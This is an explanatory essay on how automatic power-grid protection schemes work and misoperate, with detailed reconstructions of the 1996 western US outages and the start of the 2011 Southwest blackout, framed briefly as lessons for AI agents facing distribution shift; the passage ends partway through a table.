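# Wrong Operations of Automatic Grid Protection Schemes and Their Lessons for AI Agents

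## How automatic grid protection schemes work and how they go wrong

An automatic grid protection scheme disconnects power lines, generators or customers when measurements on an electricity grid meet preset conditions, without waiting for a person to act. Many schemes respond within a fraction of a second, because a disturbance on a large grid can spread before control-room operators have read the alarm. They usually stop a local failure from spreading, but they have sometimes disconnected equipment the grid needed or done nothing while the grid failed. Official investigators have reconstructed several of these events in detail. Their findings are also relevant outside power engineering, because companies now give similar work to AI agents, which are software systems that choose and carry out their own sequences of actions. Engineers have trusted protection schemes to take large, fast actions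 on their own for decades.

### Frequency, voltage and the flow of power

Large grids run on alternating current, which completes 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and Australia and 60 in North America. The heavy rotating generators in conventional power stations set this frequency. A grid stores little electricity, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. When a large power station drops out, the remaining generators cover the gap for the first few seconds with the energy of their own rotation, which slows them down and lowers the frequency. Surplus generation speeds them up and raises it. Frequency therefore directly indicates the balance between supply and demand, and it is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid.

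How fast the frequency falls depends on how much energy the rotating machines hold. The initial rate is f₀ΔP / 2E, where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the lost power and E the stored energy of rotation. On a 50 Hz grid whose machines hold 120,000 megawatt-seconds, losing 1,500 megawatts (MW) starts the frequency falling at about 0.31 Hz a second, so it would drop 1 Hz in a little over three seconds if nothing responded. With half the rotating mass, it would fall twice as fast. Solar panels and batteries connect through power electronics and add no rotating mass.

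Voltage depends more on local conditions than frequency does. In an alternating-current circuit, some of the power, called reactive power, flows back and forth between the source and the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment and does no net work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A power line does both. Its electric field produces reactive power at a fairly steady rate, while its magnetic field absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current, so a heavily loaded line lowers voltage and a nearly empty one raises it. On a hot afternoon, when long lines are full, voltage can sag. Motors then draw more current to keep turning, which deepens the sag into a voltage collapse. On a mild day, voltage can instead rise too high, and disconnecting customers makes this worse because it leaves the lines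 even emptier.

All the generators on a connected grid turn in step, or in synchronism, but they can be at different points in the cycle. Power flows along a line from the end whose voltage is ahead in the cycle to the end that lags. If the line's resistance is negligible, the power is P = (V₁V₂/X) sin δ, where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends, X is the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current) and δ is the angle between the ends. The line carries half its theoretical maximum at 30 degrees and all of it at 90 degrees. Past 90 degrees, a wider angle moves less power. Generators at the sending end then cannot deliver all their power, so they speed up and widen the angle further until the two ends lose synchronism. After a smaller disturbance, the angle swings back and forth and then settles, which engineers call a stable power swing. A part of the grid that separates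 completely becomes an island and must balance its own supply and demand.

Current divides among parallel lines according to their impedance, and on most lines nobody controls it. When one line opens, its flow shifts to the others almost at once. If three identical lines share 900 MW and one opens, the load on each of the other two rises from 300 MW to 450 MW. If each can safely carry only 400 MW, they heat up and sag, and after a while one of them trips too, leaving 900 MW on the last. This series of outages, each causing the next, is called a cascade. Losing a line also widens the voltage angle between the two ends and increases the reactive power that the remaining lines absorb, so a single event can cause problems with flow, synchronism and voltage at the same time.

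Planners guard against cascades by studying contingencies in advance. A contingency is the loss of a line, generator or other element. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, gives the usual rule in *Technical Background and Recommendations for Defence Plans* (2010). Under this rule, known as n-1, the grid must remain viable after the loss of any one element. More severe combinations of losses can still happen, and automation has to deal with many of them.

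### Relays, remedial action schemes and load shedding

The simplest piece of that automation is the protective relay, which measures current, voltage or frequency at one point and opens a circuit breaker when the measurement passes a set limit. Its main purpose is to isolate faults, such as a short circuit where a tree touches a line, before they destroy equipment. One common type, the distance relay, divides voltage by current to get an apparent impedance. A short circuit makes this impedance small, but a power swing or very heavy load at low voltage can do the same when there is no fault on the line.

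A remedial action scheme (RAS) is "designed to detect predetermined system conditions and automatically take corrective actions", according to the official definition quoted in Henneberg and Erwin's *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, which describes the North American rules for such schemes. The corrective action may be to trip healthy generators, disconnect customers or rearrange the network. These schemes have a wider purpose than ordinary protection. ENTSO-E's *Special Protection Schemes* (2012) describes them as protecting the capability to supply power, whereas a relay protects a specific piece of equipment. Its examples include a Belgian scheme that isolates a 1,000 MW generating unit when a specified line is lost, and one that disconnects customers in Italy when lines between Switzerland and Italy go down.

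Utilities build these schemes largely because doing so is cheaper and faster than building new lines. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's grids, adds in *Special Protection Systems (SPS) and Remedial Action Schemes (RAS)* (2013) that permits or terrain sometimes rule out a new line. The schemes also bring new risks. NERC quotes a 2010 study by McCalley and colleagues, which warns that a scheme can fail when needed, activate by accident, or interact with other schemes in unintended ways. Henneberg and Erwin counted 552 schemes in North America around 2016, 282 of them in the western region. The number in Australia is growing, according to *Remedial Action Scheme Guidelines* from AEMO, the national market operator.

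Underfrequency load shedding is the last resort when generation falls far short of demand. Relays at many substations measure frequency locally and disconnect blocks of customers in steps. A plan might cut 5 per cent of demand at 49.0 Hz, another 5 per cent at 48.8 Hz, and so on until the frequency stops falling. The scheme is robust but crude because the relays operate without a central controller and regardless of what caused the shortage.

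The names vary by region, and the same words sometimes cover different things.

| Kind of automation | North America | Europe | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of one piece of equipment | Protective relay | Protection relay | Protection relay |
| Predefined action to protect the wider grid | Remedial action scheme; formerly also special protection system | Special protection scheme for foreseen events; system protection scheme for extreme ones | Remedial action scheme; also special protection scheme |
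| Disconnection of customers as frequency falls | Underfrequency load shedding | Low frequency demand disconnection | Underfrequency load shedding, one kind of emergency frequency control scheme |

In the United States, the federal energy regulator, FERC, ended long-standing confusion over the terms "special protection system" and "remedial action scheme" (RAS) by approving a single definition for both, in force since April 2017. In Australia, AEMO's *Draft Remedial Action Scheme Guidelines* (2022) uses the latter name, while *Emergency frequency control schemes*, from the rule-making commission AEMC, uses "special protection scheme". Engineers also use "system integrity protection scheme" for a broader group that includes load shedding. NERC excludes underfrequency load shedding from its definition of a RAS and regulates it separately. In Europe, the full set of schemes that an operator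 keeps ready against a collapse is called a "defence plan".

### One scheme from arming to reset

Suppose a power station with three 300 MW units supplies a city through two lines, A and B, each able to carry 500 MW. With both lines in service, the station can run at its full 900 MW. If either line opens, the other has to carry the station's entire output and is overloaded if that output exceeds 500 MW. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), the North American standard for such schemes, describes a plant of this kind and, in a separate example, a scheme that arms when the combined flow on two lines exceeds 500 MW. The other numbers are invented.

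The first step is arming, which enables the scheme to act. A controller arms the scheme only when the combined flow is above 500 MW, because below that level the loss of a line does no harm and tripping generators would remove useful supply. On some schemes, operators do the arming by hand. A scheme can be in service with every component working and still be unarmed because the flow is low. Operators can also block a scheme, which prevents it from acting whatever happens.

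In the measurement step, auxiliary contacts on each circuit breaker show whether the breaker is open. A contact can stick or give a false reading, so designers often add a second detector, such as one that responds when the current on the line drops almost to zero. That detector also detects when a line has opened only at its far end.

The trigger logic then combines the inputs. It may run on an industrial computer or just a few relays wired together. In this example, if the scheme is armed and either line opens, the logic trips one generating unit when the station was producing 750 MW or less, and two units when it was producing more. The threshold is 750 MW because tripping one of three equal units leaves two thirds of the output, and two thirds of 750 MW is 500 MW.

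The controller sends a trip signal to the breakers of the chosen units. At 720 MW it removes one unit and leaves 480 MW on the surviving line. At 900 MW it removes two and leaves 300 MW, much less than the line could carry, because the controller can only trip whole units.

Finally, the scheme resets. Once the flow has dropped below the arming level, the controller disarms the scheme until the station next runs at high output on two lines. Errors in arming or resetting can occur without any immediate effect. NERC lists failure to arm, unnecessary arming and failure to reset among the possible faults, but in 2013 it recommended that owners need not report them when no wrong action had followed.

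This scheme acts when it detects an open line, because an overload is expected to follow, but it never measures the overload itself. NERC calls such schemes event-based and distinguishes them from parameter-based schemes, which infer the event from a sudden change in power, angle or some other quantity. Both are forms of open-loop control, in which the trigger determines the action and no feedback from the result corrects it. ENTSO-E contrasts event-based schemes with response-based ones, which act only after measured quantities have left their permitted range.

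These schemes act on a proxy for the real problem because there is no time to confirm the problem itself when a grid is about to lose synchronism. The link between the proxy and the problem, such as between an open line and a dangerous overload, comes from a study and holds only while the grid resembles the one studied.

### Dependability and security

Any automatic scheme can fail to act when it should, or act when it should not. Dependability is the certainty that it will act when needed, and security, which here does not mean cybersecurity, is the certainty that it will not act otherwise. Steps that improve one often weaken the other.

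Suppose each detector misses 2 per cent of the events it should catch, wrongly signals in 2 per cent of the disturbances that call for no action, and errs independently of the others. If two detectors must both signal before the scheme acts, a false operation requires both to be wrong, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.02, or 4 in 10,000. But the scheme now fails to act if either detector misses an event, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98², or 396 in 10,000. Letting either detector trigger the scheme reverses the two figures. If there are three detectors and at least two must signal, either kind of error requires at least two detectors to be wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 12 in 10,000.

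| Arrangement | Missed events per 10,000 that need action | False operations per 10,000 that do not |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 200 | 200 |
| Two detectors, both must signal | 396 | 4 |
| Two detectors, either is enough | 4 | 396 |
| Three detectors, two must agree | 12 | 12 |

Two-out-of-three voting is both more dependable and more secure than a single detector, but it requires two more detectors. It is somewhat less secure than a pair of detectors that must agree, but much more dependable. NERC mentions other ways to increase dependability: duplicate components, backup schemes and "over-tripping", which means disconnecting more than necessary so that enough is disconnected even if one breaker stays shut.

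A second trigger condition can check something other than the event the first one detects. The designer of the two-line scheme could require that line A has opened and that line B is carrying more than 500 MW. That would prevent a needless trip when the contact on A gives a false reading. But the scheme would not work whenever the meter on B is broken, and it would be slower if the flow takes a moment to register.

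Whether it is worse for a scheme to act wrongly or to fail to act depends on its purpose. For schemes meant only for rare, extreme events, NERC advised designers to emphasise security (not acting when the scheme shouldn't), because acting would be a mistake nearly all the time. Where the extreme event could split or collapse an entire interconnected grid, NERC advised them to consider both security and dependability (acting when the scheme should), and suggested voting as a way to achieve both.

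The results in the table depend heavily on the assumption that the detectors fail independently. Suppose that in 1 of every 100 disturbances that call for no action, the grid is in a state that no one studied, and all three detectors give the same wrong signal because they have the same settings. Voting then yields about 112 false operations in 10,000 such disturbances instead of 12. Extra detectors protect well against a broken part but give almost no protection against a wrong premise that they all share.

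### Misoperation

The official North American term for protection that goes wrong is misoperation. NERC's *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction* defines it as the failure of a composite protection system "to operate as intended for protection purposes". The *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025), from NERC's regional body ReliabilityFirst, still uses that definition. A composite protection system includes all the layers of protection on one element. If a transformer's main relay fails but another of the transformer's own relays clears the fault properly, the event does not count as a misoperation.

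NERC sorts misoperations into six categories. Protection can fail to trip, trip too slowly or trip unnecessarily, and each of these can happen during a fault or in some other condition, such as a power swing. In a failure to trip during a fault, a transformer's relays may all fail to operate for a short circuit inside it, so that relays at remote substations have to cut off the whole area. In a failure to trip without a fault, a generator may lose its magnetic field and stay connected when its protection should have disconnected it. NERC counts a trip as slow only if the delay caused the protection of another element to operate. In NERC's example of an unnecessary trip during a fault, someone has left a switch in the off position, so a blocking signal is not sent and a healthy line trips for a fault on a different line.

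In a 2011 letter that NERC reproduces, Gerry Cauley, its president at the time, wrote that protection schemes rarely operate wrongly because a relay has failed internally. He pointed instead to incorrect settings, poor coordination with other devices, inadequate maintenance and testing, and lost communications or power supplies. People had made most of these errors long before the relay acted on them.

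The definition does not apply to remedial action schemes. NERC excluded them from that standard, and the later version of its *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction* keeps the exclusion. In 2013 NERC had proposed a separate definition for these schemes with four parts: failure to operate, unnecessary operation, an unintended adverse response from the grid, and failure to mitigate the problem. The last two go beyond the ordinary notion of a malfunction, because a scheme in perfect working order can produce either. The standard that NERC's board adopted in 2016 requires owners to determine after every operation whether conditions appropriately triggered the scheme, whether it responded as designed, whether it was effective, and whether the grid responded in an unintended or adverse way.

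### Design mismatch and the design envelope

Those questions can have different answers for the same event. Suppose the power station with two lines is now producing 600 MW. Line A opens, and the scheme trips one unit as designed, which removes 200 MW. But a large plant elsewhere has just failed, and frequency is already falling. Line B could have carried the full 600 MW for perhaps a quarter of an hour, long enough for operators to reduce the station's output once the shortage had passed. The trigger was genuine, the logic ran correctly and the overload disappeared, but the grid was still worse off because it lost 200 MW when it was already short of power.

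An operation that follows the scheme's design exactly but is wrong for the conditions is a design mismatch. The term, which is not NERC's, covers cases where an owner can answer "yes, it responded as designed" even though the outcome was bad. A mismatch can also be a failure to act. Suppose the utility taps line A halfway along to supply a new town that uses 300 MW, and the station runs at 900 MW. If the section beyond the town opens, line A still carries 300 MW to the town, and the other 600 MW flows onto line B, 100 MW over its limit. A scheme that monitors only the breakers at the power station does not act, because none of its inputs change. NERC uses a tapped line like this as its example of a grid change that calls for new inputs and new logic.

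Mismatches occur when a scheme operates outside its design envelope, the range of grid conditions for which engineers studied and set it. Sometimes an event pushes the grid outside that range. ENTSO-E distinguishes normal contingencies (the loss of one element) and exceptional ones (an uncommon but foreseen combination) from "out-of-range" contingencies, which are rare, vary widely in cause and effect, and are hard to predict. Special protection schemes in the European sense deal with the foreseen kinds. They remain armed during out-of-range contingencies, although nobody has verified how they will behave in every one.

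Ordinary changes to the grid can also take a scheme outside the conditions it was designed for. Demand may grow on a feeder that the scheme is meant to disconnect, so that it would now disconnect too much. Another utility may install a scheme nearby. NERC gives the example of a scheme that reconfigures the network and changes the available fault current, so that the settings of otherwise unrelated relays are no longer right. Because of such changes, NERC requires planners to re-evaluate schemes periodically.

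The same problem affects ordinary relays, and the definition of misoperation can obscure it. NERC gives the example of a line relay that trips on a stable power swing. It classes the trip as a misoperation if the owner had enabled a function to block tripping during swings and that function failed. If the owner had never enabled the function, the classification is less clear, though the effect on the grid is the same. One could call the trip unnecessary because the line had no fault, or argue that the relay operated as its owner intended.

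The line between misoperation and mismatch is not sharp. An engineer who enters the wrong setting causes a misoperation. If the setting was correctly derived from a study of the grid but the grid has since changed, the result is a mismatch. A setting from a careless study could count as either. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Engineers can usually fix a misoperation by replacing a relay, turning a switch or correcting a setting. After a mismatch, every component may pass its test, because a functional test checks whether the scheme responds as expected to known conditions. Engineers then need to revise the set of conditions the scheme was designed for.

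### AI agents and distribution shift

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and taking a series of actions with little human direction. For example, an agent asked to repair a failing program may read files, run tests, rewrite code and install software, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Its behaviour comes from training a model on large numbers of examples and practice tasks, rather than from developers writing down a trigger and a response for each situation. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was designed, trained or tested for and those in which it is used. It occurs when a model trained to recognise pedestrians in daylight photographs is used at dusk, or when a coding agent that has practised only on disposable test machines is used on a company's live servers. The term comes from statistics, where a "distribution"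 describes how often each kind of case occurs, so a shift can be a change in the proportions of familiar cases as well as the appearance of new ones.

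## Western United States, July 1996: the same failure on two consecutive days

On 2 July 1996 a tree and a faulty relay set off the remedial action scheme (RAS) at the Jim Bridger power station in Wyoming. The scheme operated as designed, and about half a minute later the western North American grid broke into five islands. The next afternoon the same tree, relay and scheme started the sequence again, but the disturbance stayed within one Idaho utility. The Western Systems Coordinating Council, then the reliability body for a grid running from western Canada to northern Mexico, investigated both events. The Bonneville Power Administration (2023), a federal power agency in the Northwest, released the council's report after a records request.

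### The first tenth of a second

Jim Bridger is a coal-fired station with four units. Three 345-kilovolt (kV) lines carried most of its power west into Idaho. On 2 July the station was producing about 2,000 MW, mostly for southeast Idaho and Utah, where summer demand was at record levels.

At 14:24:37 mountain time, the line from Jim Bridger to the Kinport substation sagged too close to a tree, and current arced across the gap. Protective relays opened the line in a twentieth of a second. Almost at once, a relay with a failed delay timer opened the parallel line to Goshen too, although that line had no fault.

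The RAS was designed to respond to this kind of loss. It tripped two of the four units, removing 1,040 MW of generation, and switched on a shunt capacitor at Kinport rated to supply 175 megavars (MVAR) of reactive power. It also bypassed series capacitors on two other lines. A series capacitor cancels part of a line's reactance, so the line can carry more power while absorbing less reactive power.

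The council found that the scheme had operated correctly and that the loss of the two units should have been the last significant event of the afternoon. The disturbance was small for a grid whose demand peaked at around 118,000 MW that summer (Taylor and Erickson, 1997, *Recording and analyzing the July 2 cascading outage*). Frequency dipped only from 60 to 59.9 Hz, and generators across the West replaced the missing power within seconds.

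### Why voltage collapsed after the scheme had acted

The replacement power had to reach Idaho from the west. Flow into the state rose by about 300 MW on the 230 kV lines from Oregon and Washington, and by 400 MW, later 500 MW, on a single 500 kV line from southern Oregon that had been carrying about 195 MW. At 695 MW, that line's magnetic field would have absorbed nearly 13 times as much reactive power, even if the voltage had held steady. Boise, at the end of these long routes, was already short of voltage support. A generating unit at the nearby Brownlee hydroelectric plant that could supply roughly 100 MVAR was out of service, and one of two voltage-supporting machines at the Boise Bench substation was stuck at a fixed output.

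Venkatasubramanian and Li, in *Analysis of 1996 Western American Electric Blackouts*, later calculated how the shortage grew. They started from the grid's state just before the fault, applied the afternoon's events in order, and computed the reactive margin at Boise and Brownlee. A positive margin is the amount of reactive power a substation could lose before the grid no longer had a steady operating point, and a negative margin is the extra amount it would have needed for the grid to have one. The times below come from the council's record.

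| Seconds after the fault | Event | Immediate cause | Margin at each substation afterwards (MVAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Normal operation | | +145 |
| 0.05 | Jim Bridger–Kinport line opens | Arc to a tree | +110 |
| Under 0.1 | Jim Bridger–Goshen line opens, and the RAS acts | Failed timer in a relay | −70 |
| 1.8 | Round Up–LaGrande line opens in Oregon | Corroded connection in a relay | −75 |
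| 10 | Capacitor switches on at Anaconda, Montana | Automatic voltage control | −60 |
| About 14 to 25 | Three small units at C.J. Strike and the Lucky Peak generator trip | At C.J. Strike, protection against excess field current | −150 |
| 23.9 | Mill Creek–Antelope line opens between Montana and Idaho | Distance relay, under heavy load | −170 |
| 27.2 to 28.1 | Four Brownlee–Boise lines open | Distance relays, at low voltage | |
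| 29.6 to 29.7 | Three California–Oregon lines open | Line relays, at very low voltage | |

The margin turned negative when the second line opened and the RAS acted. The scheme itself caused part of the drop. Venkatasubramanian and Li measured the margin at Boise alone as about +10 MVAR with the series capacitors in service and −140 MVAR with them bypassed. This does not make the bypass the cause of the blackout, because +10 MVAR was a very thin margin, and losing the LaGrande line was enough to use it up in the same model. The scheme did have to act, because with two of the three lines out and all four units running, the power flow was infeasible from the start.

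The second method, which simulated the grid over time, gave less severe results. The margin calculation assumes that customers draw constant power whatever the voltage, but real demand falls somewhat as voltage sags. In the simulations, Boise's voltage settled at a poor but stable 205 kV after the loss of both lines and the RAS action. It also withstood the loss of the LaGrande line. When the three C.J. Strike units were lost, which together produced only about 80 MW, the voltage slid for over a minute and collapsed 87 seconds after the fault. An extra 15 MVAR at Boise delayed the collapse to 322 seconds. In the actual event, the Mill Creek line also opened, and Boise's voltage fell from about 210 kV to 150 kV in roughly three seconds.

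Venkatasubramanian and Li had to alter the planners' model to reproduce this, because the simulated voltages recovered in the original version. Generators produce reactive power using current in their field windings, and limiters reduce that current before the windings overheat. The original model lacked those limiters in Idaho, so the simulated generators there kept supplying reactive power that the real ones could not sustain. The collapse appeared only after they added the limiters and represented 40 per cent of Idaho's demand as motors. They tuned the model to recordings of the event, so its agreement with those recordings is weak evidence for any single detail. But the original result suggests that even if planners had studied these exact conditions with their usual data, they might have expected the grid to survive.

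### How the cascade spread

Two of the relays that opened lines were broken. The one at Jim Bridger had the failed timer, and engineers at the Bonneville Power Administration found corrosion inside a crimped connection in the LaGrande line's relay. Technicians had tested that relay in March, but routine maintenance would not have revealed the fault, which stayed harmless until a disturbance pushed enough current through the line.

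Most of the equipment that tripped later had not failed. A distance relay can respond to heavy current at low voltage as if it were a short circuit, which is why the Mill Creek line and the four lines into Boise opened when Idaho needed every transmission line it had. Protection at C.J. Strike likewise disconnected three small generators to keep them from overheating, but this removed their support from the grid. As voltage fell, automatic controls on the direct-current line from Oregon to Los Angeles raised the current to keep power constant, which further burdened the surrounding alternating-current network.

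The loss of the California–Oregon lines interrupted more than 4,000 MW. A different RAS then tripped 2,447 MW of generation in the Northwest, which had a surplus, while the rest of the grid was about 5,000 MW short. Underfrequency load shedding then did the most to save the system, but it acted unevenly. Relays in Utah and Colorado cut about 3,000 MW of demand while those states were still connected to Arizona and California. The power this freed surged south, and the connecting lines tripped as the two areas lost synchronism. The Rocky Mountain area became an island with too much generation. Its frequency reached 61.1 Hz, it lost 2,000 MW of generation, and the frequency then fell to 59.3 Hz, which forced more load shedding. Operators there also mistakenly set a link to the eastern grid to export about 110 MW instead of importing it, and took three minutes to correct the error.

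| Island | Demand lost (MW) | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| California, Arizona, New Mexico and southern Nevada | 4,484 | 1,183,000 |
| Northwest, Montana and western Canada | 100 | 7,452 |
| Utah, Colorado and most of Wyoming | 3,348 | 572,860 |
| Southern Idaho and part of eastern Oregon | 3,368 | 425,000 |
| Northern Nevada | 550 | 61,700 |

These figures add up to 11,850 MW and about 2.25 million customers, roughly a tenth of those on the western grid. Hauer and Dagle (1999), in *Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events*, give a slightly lower total of 11,743 MW. Most customers had power again within half an hour, but restoration took more than six hours in southern Idaho, where the blackout was nearly total. Underfrequency load shedding did not protect Idaho because the problem there was falling voltage, and the local utility, Idaho Power, had no plan for disconnecting customers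 when voltage fell. In Venkatasubramanian and Li's model, cutting 40 per cent of the demand at Boise would have restored a steady operating point even after the Mill Creek line opened.

### The flows that planners had not studied

Every major path on the grid was within its known transfer limit when the tree caused the first fault, but according to the council, planners had not studied that day's combination of conditions. Rivers in the Northwest were unusually high for July, so hydroelectric output was near its record. Canada was sending large amounts of power south, and 4,260 MW was flowing from Oregon to California. The Northwest was also exporting power east to Idaho and Utah, while coal plants in Wyoming and Utah ran at high output to meet record demand. The council concluded that operators had unknowingly been violating its reliability criteria, because the grid could not withstand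 an outage that the criteria required it to survive.

In testimony to Congress that November, Edwards (1996, *Written Statement from The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power*) went further, attributing the disturbance directly to a failure to study and prepare for the loss of the two Jim Bridger lines. Edwards also said that people had considered the flow patterns unlikely. The claim that the loss was not studied is hard to take literally, because the RAS was built to respond to that very loss. Both can be true if engineers had studied what the loss would do to the power station and its remaining lines, but not to voltage in Boise on a day like 2 July.

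There had also been a warning in December 1994, when a fault on one 345 kV line from Jim Bridger led a relay to trip a parallel circuit by mistake. The western grid broke up within about a minute and lost 9,336 MW of demand. Hauer and Dagle write that the July breakup followed almost exactly the same path. The 1994 event showed that a false trip beside a real fault at Jim Bridger could bring down the whole interconnection, but it did not fully reveal the summer weakness because it happened on a winter night, when the Northwest was importing power from California. After 2 July it was therefore hard to call the trigger unforeseeable, even if the summer flows were new.

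### 3 July: the sequence begins again

Crews patrolling the Kinport line had not yet found the tree. Recordings that reached engineers on 3 July pointed to the relay on the Goshen line, but the engineers were not certain in time to disconnect it. At 14:03 the Kinport line arced to the same tree, the same relay opened the Goshen line, and the RAS again tripped two units.

Overnight, operators had cut the limit on transfers from Oregon to California from 4,800 MW to 4,000 MW while engineers ran new studies. They had also reduced the power scheduled through Idaho from the Northwest and changed which generators were running. The Brownlee unit had returned to service. This time Boise's voltage dipped and then steadied at 224 kV, close to normal.

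The Brownlee plant was supplying all the reactive power it could, and its operators received alarms that the generators were at their limits. Worried that the generators might trip, the operators switched the voltage regulators to manual and lowered the setting. This eased the strain on the generators but reduced voltage support for Boise, where the voltage fell to 205 kV over three minutes. Idaho Power's dispatchers recognised the pattern from the day before and disconnected 600 MW of customer load over the next two minutes. Voltage immediately recovered to 230 kV. Nearly all the customers had power again within an hour, and the disturbance did not spread beyond Idaho Power's system.

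In its summary, the council credited the dispatchers with preventing a second collapse. In its detailed account, it wrote that it was unclear whether they would have needed to disconnect any customers if Brownlee had kept up its full support. These statements can both be true, because people at the plant started the voltage decline and the dispatchers then stopped it. Idaho Power later trained the plant's operators and posted written instructions at their workstations.

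### How far the two days can be compared

The pair of events resembles a natural experiment, because the fault, the relay error and the RAS's tripping of two units all recurred within 24 hours. The scheme's response led to a near-total blackout of southern Idaho on the first day, but on the second the voltage was steady at 224 kV before any dispatcher had intervened. This is good evidence that the outcome depended heavily on the condition of the surrounding grid, which the scheme could not change.

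The comparison cannot show which change made the difference, because the transfer limits, the schedules, the generation pattern and the Brownlee unit all changed together. Venkatasubramanian and Li's figures allow a rough check on the Brownlee unit. Their static model of 2 July needed about 170 MVAR of extra supply after the RAS had acted if all of it came from Brownlee, and the missing unit could provide about 100. Its reactive power alone would not have been enough, although the unit would also have reduced the power Boise had to import. The lower transfers probably mattered too. The LaGrande line, the C.J. Strike units and the Mill Creek line do not appear among the events of 3 July, which may be as much a result of the healthier voltage as a cause of it.

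Dispatchers had minutes to act on 3 July and had seen the day before what a falling voltage in Boise could lead to, but on 2 July the California–Oregon lines had opened within 30 seconds of the fault. The second day therefore does not prove that dispatchers could have prevented the failure on 2 July. The council sensibly asked Idaho Power to consider disconnecting customers automatically at low voltage, and left it to further studies to establish whether this would have worked on 2 July.

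Several units at McNary, a hydroelectric plant on the Columbia River, tripped on 2 July because of trouble in the equipment that supplies their field current. Engineers did not allow for this when they set new transfer limits for the rest of the summer. On 10 August, after several lines near Portland had failed, the McNary units tripped again during a larger breakup that cut off 7.5 million customers.

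### Rebuilding the scheme with voting controllers

By 2009 PacifiCorp, which operates Jim Bridger and owns it jointly with Idaho Power, was replacing the RAS because the old equipment had become obsolete and hard to expand. *PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS* (Miller, Schloss and colleagues, 2009) describes the new design as two independent systems, each with three controllers that vote on every input, internal calculation and output. A system can trip a unit only if at least two of its three controllers agree, and either system can act alone. The two systems have separate batteries and networks. The scheme takes less than 17 thousandths of a second from input to output.

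The owners had good reason to guard against both kinds of error. The lines cross high, rugged country and have a fault about every nine days on average. If the scheme fails to act when the station is running near its limit, the generators can lose synchronism with the grid, while a needless operation shuts down a 530 MW coal unit at considerable cost. Voting protects against either error being caused by a single bad component, and because the system is duplicated, engineers can take one copy out for testing while the other stays in service. The designers calculated that four particular hardware failures would have to occur at the same time to stop the scheme from operating.

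Duplicating the system created a new problem, because each copy chooses which unit to trip from its own power measurements. If a reading lies near a threshold, the two copies may choose different units, and the station loses two when tripping one would have been enough. In tests the two systems disagreed "quite often", mostly because their measuring devices were scaled slightly differently. The designers added a supervisor, itself duplicated, that compares the two plans in advance and lets the system with the healthier equipment act. The supervisor needs about 12 milliseconds to decide, so they then added a timer that holds back any second event arriving within 16 milliseconds of the first.

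Very little of this would have helped on 2 July 1996, because the RAS did not break down. Both broken relays belonged to individual lines, outside the scheme. When the Goshen relay opened its line by mistake, six healthy controllers would all have correctly detected that the line was open. Their vote could not have determined whether the line should have opened, or whether tripping 1,040 MW of generation was wise when Boise was short of reactive power.

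Other parts of the redesign address the problem more directly. The new controllers recalculate their response five times a second from power flows, the season, and outages of lines, capacitors and voltage-supporting machines, and they exchange signals with Idaho Power's own scheme. Miller and colleagues explain that a scheme must assume the worst about anything it does not monitor, so each added measurement reduces needless trips. Engineers can also test the controllers on a simulator with hundreds of recorded or invented events in a few hours. These features widen the range of conditions the scheme is designed to handle, but only as far as the studies behind them. Engineers use those studies to derive tables of up to 256,000 values, in which the controllers look up their responses. Both systems use the same logic and the same tables, so voting would not catch an error in them. The voltage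 standard that Miller and colleagues cite for the scheme also applies at Jim Bridger, hundreds of kilometres from Boise, and the scheme can still bypass a series capacitor.

If the whole RAS fails, operators must reduce the station's output from more than 2,200 MW to 1,300 MW, at which it can run without the scheme. They can do this only if they know the scheme is unavailable. Self-diagnosis and alarms will probably alert them to a hardware failure, but not to a problem where all six controllers are working and their tables are based on a study that no longer matches the grid.

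## Southern California, September 2011: schemes whose interaction had not been studied

After the breakups of 1996, the western grid's reliability council set up a committee to coordinate studies of each season's power flows. Those studies had not prepared anyone for the loss of a single 500 kV line in Arizona on 8 September 2011. Within 11 minutes, 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Baja California, Mexico, lost power. Two automatic schemes did much to spread the disturbance to San Diego. One tripped generators that the city was relying on, and the other cut the city's last connection to the rest of the grid. Both acted at the settings their owners had chosen, but nobody had studied what would happen if one operated just after the other.

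FERC and NERC jointly investigated the blackout. FERC's *Staff Report on the Arizona-Southern California Outages on September 8, 2011* (2012) presents the findings as the staff's conclusions, not necessarily the commissioners'. The investigators had recordings of 30 synchronised measurements a second from across the West, so they could confidently put more than 100 events in sequence.

### Three parallel routes

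The FERC engineer Mirheydar describes three parallel corridors into the area in *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout Causes and Recommendations*. The southern corridor was a chain of 500 kV lines from Arizona to San Diego, beginning with the line from Hassayampa to North Gila. The northern one, Path 44, was a set of five 230 kV lines running south from the San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station (SONGS). The third was a weaker network of 92 to 230 kV lines between the other two, belonging mainly to a federal power agency and the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), a utility in the desert east of San Diego.

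That afternoon the temperature in IID's territory reached 46°C, and demand there was near its summer peak. But many owners had already begun autumn maintenance, and more than 600 MW of generation just across the Mexican border was out of service. Even so, the usual measures gave no cause for alarm, since the 500 kV line was carrying 78 per cent of its limit and Path 44 only 59 per cent. The line had also tripped several times before, most recently in July, without starting a cascade.

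### From the first line to the last corridor

At North Gila, a technician from Arizona Public Service (APS), the line's operator, was isolating a bank of series capacitors. While arranging help for a later step, the technician wrote the completion time of step 6 beside step 8, then continued from step 9. One of the skipped steps would have diverted the current around the capacitors. Without it, the switch began to arc as the technician cranked it open. The arc spread between two phases, and relays correctly opened the line in 43 milliseconds.

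FERC's *Sequence of Events* (2012) divides what followed into phases and gives the current on Path 44 in each. The table adds the investigators' readings at some intermediate steps. The first figure was converted from megawatts.

| Time | Event | Current on Path 44 afterwards (amperes) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15:27:39 | Normal operation | About 3,300 |
| 15:27:39 | Hassayampa–North Gila line opens | 5,900 |
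| 15:27:49 | A generator at La Rosita, Mexico, trips | 6,200 |
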